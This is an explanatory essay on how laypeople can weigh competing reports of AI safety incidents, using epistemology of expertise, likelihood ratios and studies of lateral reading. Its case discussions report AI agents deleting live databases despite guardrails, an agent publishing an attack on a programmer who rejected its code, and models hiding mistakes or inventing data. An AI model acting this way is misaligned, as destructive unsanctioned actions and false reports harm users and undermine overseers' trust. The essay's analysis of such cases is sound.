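# How nonexperts can evaluate competing claims about AI safety incidents

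## What is being judged when an AI incident is reported

An AI incident is an event in which, according to someone, an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Examples include a court filing full of invented citations, a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most people learn of such events from a news story or social media post and have to decide how much of it to believe, though very few can inspect the system involved. Dismissing a true report is as bad a mistake as accepting a false or inflated one.

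The AI Incident Database is the best-known incident database (a public catalogue of reported AI incidents, built mostly from news stories). Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, "where an AI system is implicated". They add that the database does not rule on every factual claim. An entry therefore means that somebody made a documented allegation and editors found it specific enough to record.

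Other bodies define incidents differently. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly have led to harm is a "hazard". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gathers its cases automatically from news articles and does not verify them, so a listed incident may not meet this stricter definition. As of July 2025, the field had no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

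If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, Atherton and McGregor count that as a near harm. They usually don't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

Many recent reports concern agents. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, such as editing files, running code or sending messages. Companies use the word freely in marketing, so Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ignore the label and look for evidence of what the system did. A transcript is the record of one run (the instructions the model received, the text it wrote and the actions it took). Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Behaviour in a scenario researchers built is a test finding, not an event in ordinary use, but press coverage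 often fails to distinguish the two. When Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, write that researchers have documented models trying to deceive users or evade restrictions, readers need to check whether each case happened in a test.

### Five claims in one headline

Take an invented headline: "AI agent deletes company's records on its own." It makes or implies five separate claims.

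1. The event happened: the records disappeared.
2. An AI did it.
3. No person directed it.
4. The harm was as large as the wording suggests.
5. The case shows something about AI in general.

The headline closely resembles a real incident. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a small firm that sells booking software to car rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted the firm's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

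The best evidence for the first claim comes from independent sources, meaning sources that do not rely on one another or on a shared origin. In this case, news stories alone did not provide such evidence. For example, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) relied on the founder's account, and ten more articles doing the same would have added no independent confirmation. That confirmation came from Railway, which hosted the database. Railway could see the deletion for itself and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure on its own service.

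Railway's confirmation is weaker evidence for the second claim. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said its system honoured the agent's request just as it would have honoured a person's command or an automated script. If so, the request alone could not show what had sent it, and the customer's transcript is needed to establish that. The claim that a particular system, company or person was responsible is an attribution, and it requires evidence beyond proof of the damage.

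Attribution also depends on what it means to say that an AI "did it". In December 2025 a service at Amazon's cloud division went down. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon answered that the cause was user error in setting access controls, "not AI", and that the same problem could arise with any tool or with manual action. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a tool can issue a destructive command after a person has given it access it should never have had. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change, and its point that the same problem could arise with other tools does not address what happened in this case.

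Atherton and McGregor's practical test is whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Even when the answer is clearly no, the AI can share the blame with the people who set it up.

The third claim is harder to judge, because the person with the most reason to slant the evidence usually holds it. An agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. A programmer on the project rejected the code, and a 1,100-word attack on that programmer then appeared on the agent's blog. Nobody disputes that the post appeared, but the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied having ordered it or read it in advance.

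In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer sets out the evidence for and against the agent having acted without instruction. The agent produced its research and long posts too quickly for a person to have done the work by hand, and the operator's own prose, which had spelling errors, looked nothing like the agent's. But the operator waited six days to come forward and could have messaged the agent at any point, and outsiders had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The programmer put the probability that the agent acted without instruction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5 per cent.

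Those odds are the injured party's own estimate, and nobody can check them without the full transcript. If the 20 per cent reading is true, a headline saying that an AI agent attacked a programmer "on its own" is right that the attack happened but wrong that the agent acted independently, and proof that the post existed would not expose the mistake. The 75 per cent reading also allows for degrees of independence, because an agent can act without orders and still act much as its set-up would lead one to expect. This agent ran with a personality file that called it a programming "God" and told it not to stand down. The operator may have written those lines, or the agent may have added some of them while editing its own file.

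Harm, the fourth claim, takes time to establish. The PocketOS founder at first believed that the data could not be recovered. Within days, Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored it, apparently in full, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back up with all its data. There was an outage, which lasted 30 hours according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but that entry, whose text an AI model generated, also lists "significant data loss". The OECD produces such summaries when it first adds an event, so they can omit a later recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7167* (2026) is listed under a title with the words "Reportedly Deleted", although the deletion is the one point on which the customer and host agree.

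Headlines seldom state the fifth claim, but readers infer it. A single confirmed case proves that such a thing can happen, and a second makes a fluke less likely, but two cases don't show how often it happens. Nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent from another company, Replit, deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. A rising count could reflect any of the three. Measuring the last requires figures on use, which for most kinds of AI harm either do not exist or are not public.

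The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. They do not require that the AI acted alone, since the database includes cases where people deliberately used AI to do damage. An entry therefore does not by itself prove that an AI acted independently.

### Four verdicts

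A report is genuine if the event happened and the account is roughly right about how severe it was, what caused it and how independently the AI acted. An exaggerated report describes something real but overstates one of those three. A staged incident is one that people fabricated or secretly steered, then presented as the AI's own doing. A downplayed incident is real, but the account understates or conceals it.

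People can exaggerate an incident in good faith. The first accounts of the PocketOS incident overstated the permanent loss because the founder did not yet know that Railway could recover the data.

Incidents can also be staged, as some were on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity soon spread worldwide. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts how a researcher traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the site. Li also examined the timing of posts. Agents woke on a regular cycle, so a steady rhythm suggested an agent running unattended, and an erratic one suggested a person prompting it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced.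 None of the six viral phenomena Li examined came from a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is indirect evidence and cannot show who wrote a given post, and nearly a third of the accounts fell in an ambiguous middle range. Li also warns against dismissing everything as fabrication, because tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering one another. "Staged" is therefore a far more accurate description of particular posts than of the whole site.

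The fourth verdict is easy to forget because a concealed incident produces no alarming headline. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had just hit. It then dragged her 20 feet, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise left key details out of its report to the federal road safety regulator. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later admitted giving the regulator a false record and agreed to pay $500,000. A reader on guard only against hype would have found nothing suspicious in Cruise's version, because it made the incident sound less serious than it was.

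A verdict applies to a report, and different reports of the same event can deserve different verdicts. In the Amazon dispute, if Kiro chose to delete the environment, the company understated the AI's role by saying "not AI". Otherwise, the newspaper's sources exaggerated it.

The result of an openly described test is a test finding, not a staged incident, however artificial the test looks. Suppose researchers place a model in a fictional company, give it a motive to lie, watch it lie and publish the whole set-up. They have deceived nobody. If a newspaper then omits the set-up and writes that an AI lied to its employer, the newspaper has exaggerated an honest finding.

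Even careful researchers mix the two kinds of event. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures that occur only in testing. Yet when Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found twelve matching entries for 2025. Three were reports of safety tests, three were composite narratives, and only six concerned individual people.

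### Who reports, and what they can see

Companies, users, victims and others with knowledge of an event can all report it, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes. The others include outside researchers, insiders and officials, and each kind of reporter sees a different part of the event.

| Reporter | Can see directly | Usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
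| Victims | The damage and when it occurred | The instructions behind it |
| Users | Their own transcript | Whether the same thing happens to others |
| Developers | The model, its design and often its logs | Consequences inside a customer's business |
| Outside researchers | Behaviour they can provoke and repeat in tests | Internal logs; how common the behaviour is in ordinary use |
| Insiders | Internal documents and discussions | Parts of the event outside their own team |
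| Officials | Records they can demand by law | Whatever a company withholds or falsifies |

One person can be in two of these positions. The PocketOS founder was both victim and user, and so could see the agent's account of events as well as the damage. The programmer whom MJ Rathbun attacked was only a victim, which is why that account ends with estimates of how likely each explanation is.

Developers are often best placed to explain what caused an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that someone investigating an agent incident would want activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public reports rarely contain much of this. Some laws now require reporting, but Mengesha and colleagues find them narrow. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law for the largest developers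 requires anyone to publish the reports. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

Some companies do report incidents against their own interest. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) both covered the disclosure, but two articles about one company's announcement count as one source. An unflattering admission deserves more trust than a boast, but it does not let an outsider work out what else the company knows.

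Insiders can sometimes supply missing information about an incident, though often only a fragment. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of outages, and someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI. Whoever deleted the reference could have been concealing AI's role or correcting a mistake. The engineering records of the outages might show which, but the leaked document is not enough to tell.

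## How a layperson can choose between disagreeing experts

After a serious AI incident, people who know far more than the reader often give incompatible accounts of it. One engineer says that an agent acted alone, another says that a person must have steered it, and the reader has no way to inspect the system. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-experts problem in *Experts* (2001). Goldman's novice has no opinions on the disputed subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them in judging the experts. The novice therefore can't judge experts as a scientist judges a colleague, by comparing their claims with what the scientist already knows, and has to rely on other signs.

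Goldman lists five sources of evidence for doing so:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives a similar set of questions and warns that every such strategy has problems.

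### Who could see the event

Goldman begins with a simpler case, in which a juror hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other about a crime. Even without knowing anything about the crime itself, the juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees. Goldman also imagines someone in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the stranger is blindfolded.

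Goldman uses the eyewitness to introduce the harder case of intellectual experts, whose advantage is their knowledge and reasoning. Many disputes about AI incidents are closer to the eyewitness case because they concern a single event, such as whether an agent deleted a database. A junior engineer who has read the logs is better placed to answer that question than a famous computer scientist who has seen none of the records.

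The juror's two checks, opportunity and ability, also apply here. To check opportunity, a reader can ask which records a person has seen, whether they were complete, and who supplied them. To check ability, the reader can ask whether that person could understand what the records showed. For example, a rental clerk who watches the booking system go blank is well placed to report the outage but hasn't seen what caused it.

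News reports often leave out how their sources know what they claim, which a juror would want to know. The Financial Times report on the Amazon outage relied on four people "familiar with the matter". Someone can be familiar with an outage because they read the logs, helped with the repair, or heard colleagues discuss it, and these are very different grounds for saying that Kiro chose to delete anything. Agreement among four people who had each read the logs would be strong evidence against the company's account, but if three of them had heard the story from the fourth, those three would add almost nothing.

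A witness who saw the event clearly may still be dishonest about it. Cruise knew more than anyone about what its robotaxi had done, yet it gave the regulator a false record. Readers can use the eyewitness comparison to decide whose account is worth having on a given point, but not whether to believe it.

It also doesn't help with general claims about AI, such as the claim that agents are becoming harder to control. Nobody can witness a trend like that directly. Someone who asserts it is interpreting many events and test findings, so the reader needs the rest of Goldman's list.

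### What a debate can show

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which a novice cannot check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. For example, "The model picked up this habit in training" is esoteric for nearly everyone, while "The company's public status page showed an outage that afternoon" is exoteric. Experts usually argue mostly from esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom follow the argument from premises to conclusion.

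A novice can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. Speed and smoothness are weaker evidence, because a good debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing more.

Other philosophers put even less weight on performance. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives a case from Germany. In late 2018, the country's society of lung specialists, drawing on an analysis of 400 scientific papers, argued that nitrogen oxides harm old and ill people even below the legal limit. A chest specialist argued in a published reply, signed by 113 other people, most of them doctors,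 that if such small amounts were toxic, smokers would die within months.

In January 2019 this specialist faced an epidemiologist on a television talk show. The specialist was quick and appealed to common sense, while the epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited study after study. Viewers did not know whom to believe. Grundmann points out that a short online search would have helped them. The specialist ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides. The epidemiologist had, and most scientists in the field agreed with the epidemiologist.

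In disputes about AI incidents, a confident post with one vivid comparison spreads further than a hedged technical report. Readers are safer ignoring style and checking whether each side answered the other's main point in writing. Amazon's statement about Kiro, for example, did not answer the other side's main point. Failure to answer is only weak evidence, though, because a company's lawyers may have told it to keep quiet, and a victim may not have access to the records needed to answer.

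### Why ten reports can count as one

Agreement among experts is often better evidence than a debate, but additional experts add no evidence if they only repeat someone else's view. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same place.

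The reasoning depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website receives 1,000 claims of AI incidents and 200 of them are true. Without further evidence, each claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that a reporter looks into every claim and publishes a story on 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. The reporter is four times as likely to publish a story on a true claim as on a false one, so a story has a likelihood ratio of 4.

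| Evidence for the claim | True claims | False claims | Chance that it is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One report | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| A second, independent report of equal strength | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| One report and a copy of it | 160 | 160 | 50% |

The first report raises the chance that the story is right from 20 to 50 per cent. If a second, equally reliable reporter investigates separately and confirms the story, the chance rises to 80 per cent. A website that reprints the first report would do so whether the story was right or wrong, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

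The same sum is quicker in odds. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, and multiplying by 4 again gives 4 to 1, which is 80 per cent. Goldman's general rule for two reports is:

combined likelihood ratio = (ratio for the first report) × (chance of the second report, given the first, if the claim is true ÷ chance of the second report, given the first, if the claim is false)

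For a copy, the second bracket equals 1, even if the copier is selective, as long as the selection doesn't depend on whether the stories are true. If a website reprinted the most entertaining 40 per cent of the stories it saw, it would reprint 64 of the 160 true ones and 64 of the 160 false ones, so a reprinted story would still have a 50 per cent chance of being true. Nine copies therefore add no evidence to the original report. Ten independent reports of the same strength would bring the odds to more than 260,000 to 1.

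Most real reports fall somewhere between a copy and an independent inquiry. A second reporter might read the first story, telephone the company that hosted the database, and drop the story if the company plausibly denies it. If that reporter would run 80 per cent of the true stories and 40 per cent of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the second report raises the chance that the story is true from 50 to about 67 per cent. Goldman accepts that a second source can add weight either by reaching its conclusion without going through the first or by testing the first source's reasons. An engineer who tries hard to find a mistake in another engineer's analysis of a transcript adds evidence, even without seeing new records.

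The same arithmetic applies to denials. Imagine a company that would deny an incident 90 per cent of the time whether or not it had happened. Its denial is no evidence either way, and neither are ten articles quoting it. If the company would instead deny 60 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones, a denial lowers an even chance that the incident happened to 40 per cent. This is some evidence against the incident, but far from a refutation. A reader who counts headlines could dismiss a real incident because every article repeated the same denial.

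News outlets often repeat the same claim for a reason that has little to do with laziness. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson to explain why. A reporter who writes "the company said" passes the burden of proof to the company, and so can publish a claim without deciding whether it is true. When twenty newsrooms do this with one statement, they can seem to agree that it is true.

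A layperson cannot settle a dispute just by counting the experts on each side. Goldman argues that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and form their views more independently.

Outsiders have trouble judging whether experts reached their views independently. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that novices could assume independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field so often share influences. Levy adds that scientists properly depend on one another all the time, and that it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour. People who reject a consensus know this and accuse the majority of groupthink, a charge that outsiders can't assess.

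For a single AI incident, a reader can partly check whether two reports are independent by looking at whether the second contains an observation missing from the first, whom it quotes, and what it links to. Two articles that repeat the same wrong date or misspelt name very probably share an origin. These checks catch copied news stories, but they won't show that two anonymous officials attended the same briefing, or that a company showed two outside experts the same selected logs. Where the origin stays hidden, it is reasonable to treat several reports as little better than one, though this sometimes undervalues a real second witness who cannot safely explain how they know.

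### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate has judged that the recipient knows the field's methods and accepted facts. This works best where certifiers agree on those methods and facts.

Laypeople often can't use credentials to choose between disagreeing experts on AI safety. Nobody needs a licence to call themselves an AI safety expert, and the people who comment on incidents include academics, company researchers, security engineers, philosophers and self-taught programmers. Eminence doesn't settle matters either, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing and have disagreed in public about how dangerous AI may become. Levy finds the same pattern in other long-running disputes, where both sides can point to excellent credentials. For example, a former president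 of the US National Academy of Sciences was an ally of the campaigns that cast doubt on climate science.

The disagreement, however, is mostly about the future and about AI in general. For a particular incident, a reader can check whether an expert's credentials fit the claim. In the PocketOS case, a database engineer was well placed to judge whether the lost data could be recovered, and a model tester was well placed to judge whether the agent was likely to do the same thing again. Neither had special knowledge of what the outage cost the car rental companies. Philosophers call an expert who judges questions outside their field an epistemic trespasser, and a reader can sometimes spot one by comparing the person's published work with the claim.

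Levy replies that deciding which field a question belongs to can itself take expertise. A physicist who comments on the climate might not be trespassing, because climate science uses a good deal of physics. The reply is strongest for questions such as whether an agent "meant" to deceive someone, on which machine-learning researchers, psychologists and philosophers could all claim authority, and much weaker for questions such as whether a backup existed.

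A novice can find out about an expert's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the analyses with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of the analyses paid for by drug companies. The difference need not mean that anyone lied, since an interest can also shape honest judgement. Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts has a strong interest in the answer, and the novice has no other evidence, the novice should trust the other expert more.

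Well-informed people on both sides of a dispute about an AI incident usually have something to gain. Developers benefit if the public stays calm, security firms benefit if it is alarmed, and researchers benefit from attention. Goldman also describes a bias that can affect a whole research community, which may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. A novice won't detect this bias by comparing members of that community with one another.

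Laypeople can consider whether a claim serves the speaker's interests. Someone who profits from a claim would probably make it whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A claim that goes against the speaker's interests has a higher ratio, which is why Railway's confirmation of the PocketOS deletion was useful evidence. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that someone exaggerated. For example, the victim of an AI incident who wants compensation can be telling the truth. Time notes that people with no stake in a question may also know less about it.

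### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 hardly anyone could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. A statement that only experts could assess (an "esoteric" one) will then have become one that anyone can assess (an "exoteric" one), and a person who repeatedly gets such statements right must know something that others don't. Repairs give the same kind of evidence. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell that the car starts again, and since most things one might try would fail, luck is a poor explanation for a mechanic's repeated success. The novice can then extend trust from proven experts to the people they train or recommend.

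Outsiders can check some claims about AI incidents within days, as they could with the claim that PocketOS had permanently lost its data. If a researcher predicts that other laboratories will see the same behaviour in their own tests, outsiders can later check whether they did. Readers can also compare a company's first account of an incident with the facts that come out afterwards. Cruise's first account failed that comparison, so its next report to a regulator deserved more suspicion.

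Levy's objection starts from the same mechanic. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The public often has the same problem with safety warnings. If a developer withdraws a model because a researcher warned about it, nobody finds out whether the model would have done harm, so the researcher can look like either a saviour or an alarmist. In lasting disputes, the two sides also disagree about what counts as a success. Levy adds that when track records are clear to everybody, the argument tends to end, so "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".

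Even a perfectly readable track record can mislead. Huang's *Track Records* simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round. In one version, they relied only on their own tosses. In the other, they also adjusted their beliefs towards those of the colleagues who had best predicted the tosses, and everyone's record was public and correct. The scientists who used the records ended up less accurate on average, and the most respected among them were less often the most accurate.

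Luck explains much of this. After a few tosses, some of the scientists with the best records have just been lucky, and their errors spread to everyone who consults them. Opinions then become so similar that later predictions barely separate the good scientists from the bad. When Huang made the scientists watch 50 tosses before consulting anyone, they became much more accurate than scientists who worked alone. Having half of them consult scientists chosen at random helped less.

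Unlike most newspaper readers, the scientists in Huang's model both gather evidence and listen to colleagues, and Huang warns against reading too much into a simple model. Still, judging experts by short track records is risky. If 40 commentators each guess at random whether three reported incidents are genuine, about five will get all three right. An expert who became famous for one correct call about AI may also have been lucky.

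### Anderson's criteria and the journalist's advisers

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge which scientists to trust, and she uses global warming as the test case.

Time sets out Anderson's criteria, starting with expertise. Laypeople rank lowest, people trained in related fields rank higher, and active researchers and leaders in the field itself rank highest. The second criterion is honesty, and warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data, and misrepresenting opponents. A trustworthy expert must also respond to evidence. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils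 leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original sentence. Even a layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't responded to the evidence. Finally, the layperson should look for a consensus among the relevant experts, in surveys or in statements by scientific academies, and suspend judgement if there isn't one.

The test of responsiveness carries over best to AI incidents. A commentator would fail it by still writing that PocketOS had lost everything after both the host and the customer had reported the data restored. A sceptic who kept calling an incident invented after the company responsible had confirmed it would also fail.

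Anderson's hierarchy of experts carries over badly to AI incidents, because a leader of the field may have seen none of the evidence. Anderson also counts it against researchers if they go to the press before presenting their work to peers. But people often disclose AI incidents first on a company website, on a blog or in a newspaper, so applying this rule strictly would mean dismissing true reports along with false ones. It is fairer to ask whether the person has released enough evidence for others to check the claim.

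Climate scientists had decades to reach a consensus, but a week after an AI incident there is no survey of experts or academy statement, so Anderson's advice would be to suspend judgement. That is sound if the reader applies it to each claim separately. A reader can accept that a database disappeared without deciding whether a person ordered it deleted. Suspending judgement means treating a claim as unsettled, but readers can easily start treating an unproven claim as untrue.

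Finding one qualified dissenter does not show that experts are divided. Time retells an example from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided against giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, citing scientific papers that called it dangerous. The papers existed, but according to Collins, a search of a medical database would have shown that they were old and rare, and that specialists had moved on. A reporter can almost always find someone with a doctorate to call an AI incident a hoax or the start of a catastrophe, so it matters whether anyone who has examined the case agrees.

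Journalists have an advantage over Goldman's novice because they can call specialists. Zvi Reich, a scholar of journalism, told Time that he wants reporters to build a "shadow board", a standing panel of specialists for every major subject they cover. He wants them to choose its members systematically and consult them before deciding whether there is a story. For AI incidents, a board might include a database engineer, a security specialist and someone who tests models, none of them employed by the companies in the news. These advisers wouldn't have seen the logs of a new incident, but they could tell a reporter which parts of an account are technically possible and which records would settle the rest.

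Reich has grown less confident that novices can judge experts well. In 2020, Reich and two co-authors were cautiously optimistic that journalists could sometimes pick the right experts, but Reich has since told Time that the strategies for doing so work only "arbitrarily". The political philosopher Moore told Time that there are "no shortcuts". Moore thinks journalists overstep if they pick winners in expert debates. But choosing whom to quote already involves judging who is credible.

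### Should novices try to choose at all?

Levy would give up the problem as Goldman posed it, arguing that each of the five sources requires knowledge that novices lack. They need it to tell a good rebuttal from a slick one, to see whether a consensus formed properly, and to judge how far money has distorted research. If experts are unreliable when they stray into a neighbouring field, novices who rule on a dispute between experts must be at least as unreliable. People who learn that they formed a belief this way therefore have a reason to doubt it.

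Levy accepts that people use these criteria and can gain knowledge by doing so, but they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts the professors it appoints, and someone who trusts a television channel trusts the experts it invites. A person who starts with bad sources can therefore check credentials carefully and still believe the wrong expert. Levy would focus on improving the environment in which people judge experts, so that visible signs of reliability match actual reliability. He wants something for knowledge similar to the trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules that societies developed to let strangers deal with one another as trade grew.

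This is a serious objection, but it applies to some questions about AI incidents more than others. Levy is mainly concerned with long disputes over large bodies of science, in which well-funded groups imitate real expertise. A dispute over an incident often includes plain questions of fact. A novice can learn whether a service came back online, or whether a company admitted an offence in court, without judging the science. This still requires some trust, in a court record for example, but much less than accepting a theory of why models deceive. The novice is much closer to the position Levy describes when the question is why an agent acted as it did, or what one case implies about the next generation of models.

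A novice also doesn't have to decide which expert is right. Raising the probability of a claim from 20 to 50 per cent because of one report is a more modest step than siding with an expert, and easier to reverse. Levy could fairly answer that in practice the likelihood ratio of 4 comes from the reader's existing trust in the reporter. The arithmetic keeps a reader from counting the same evidence twice, but it doesn't show how good that evidence is.

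Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, find a different gap in Goldman's account, which assumes that novices are competent and unbiased. Drawing on work by Hugo Mercier, they show that people already judge messages in ways that resemble Goldman's list, by considering a source's past performance, how many others agree, and whether the source has reason to take care. But people also accept a message more readily when it fits what they already believe, and groups of people depart from good practice in systematic ways. A reader who expects AI to escape human control and a reader who thinks the subject is hype can both work through Goldman's five sources of evidence in good faith, yet each look hardest for faults in the report they dislike.

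## Experiments on how people check claims

Goldman's criteria set out what a careful reader could look for when experts disagree. Psychologists and education researchers have tested how people check information online, and whether lessons or a chatbot make them better at it. The experiments used websites, news stories, health videos and general articles about AI. None asked people to judge news reports of real AI incidents, so applying the results to such reports takes some guesswork.

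### Reading less of the page

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers, and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants could click on anything or search elsewhere, and they thought aloud as they worked.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared two articles about school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and 60 per cent of the students preferred the College. When Wineburg and McGrew scored people's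 conclusions about the College's site from 0 to 2, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The fact-checkers did better by reading less. They left the College's opening page after 32 seconds on average, and one left after eight seconds to look the group up on Wikipedia. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. Eight of the ten historians also left the opening page, after 88 seconds on average, but seven never looked into the organisation behind it. Seven historians remarked on the article's references, and students liked its layout and lack of adverts, all of which any organisation can arrange.

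Another task used a website that argued against raising the minimum wage. Its "About" page credited a non-profit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created the institute. Every fact-checker found the firm, in about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians and 40 per cent of the students also found it, but took about twice as long.

Leaving the page wasn't enough by itself. One historian opened a new tab, searched only for the website's name, which was mistyped, and got a full page of results from the organisation under investigation. Stanford News (2017) reported that even when historians and students read laterally, they clicked indiscriminately on links near the top of the results. One fact-checker, by contrast, skipped the first four results.

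Wineburg and McGrew studied only ten fact-checkers, all of them professionals. Their study showed how skilled people check claims, but it leaves open whether other people can learn to do the same.

### Teaching people to check

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested lessons in lateral reading in an urban American school district. Teachers gave 271 high school students six one-hour lessons over three months, while 228 students in other classes took the ordinary government course. The trained students improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible. Education Week (2020) reported that the researchers had randomly assigned three of six schools to use the lessons. With so few schools, one unusually good or bad school could have greatly affected the results.

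In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 316 trained students with 287 others who had the same teachers, and found that training increased the use of lateral reading. Two other studies give weaker support because they compared students' scores only with their own earlier scores. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reported gains among 87 college students in an online course, and *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum* (2022) reported gains among 574 ninth-graders who had the lessons in biology or geography. Some of those students may have improved only because they had seen a similar test before.

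Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of training in how to assess sources, with 17,120 participants. Training raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations on average, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 66 per cent of untrained people. Training in lateral reading raised them by 0.55, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 71 per cent. These averages include tests of knowledge and search habits. On tests of judging whether a source was credible, the average gain across all kinds of training was 0.29 standard deviations.

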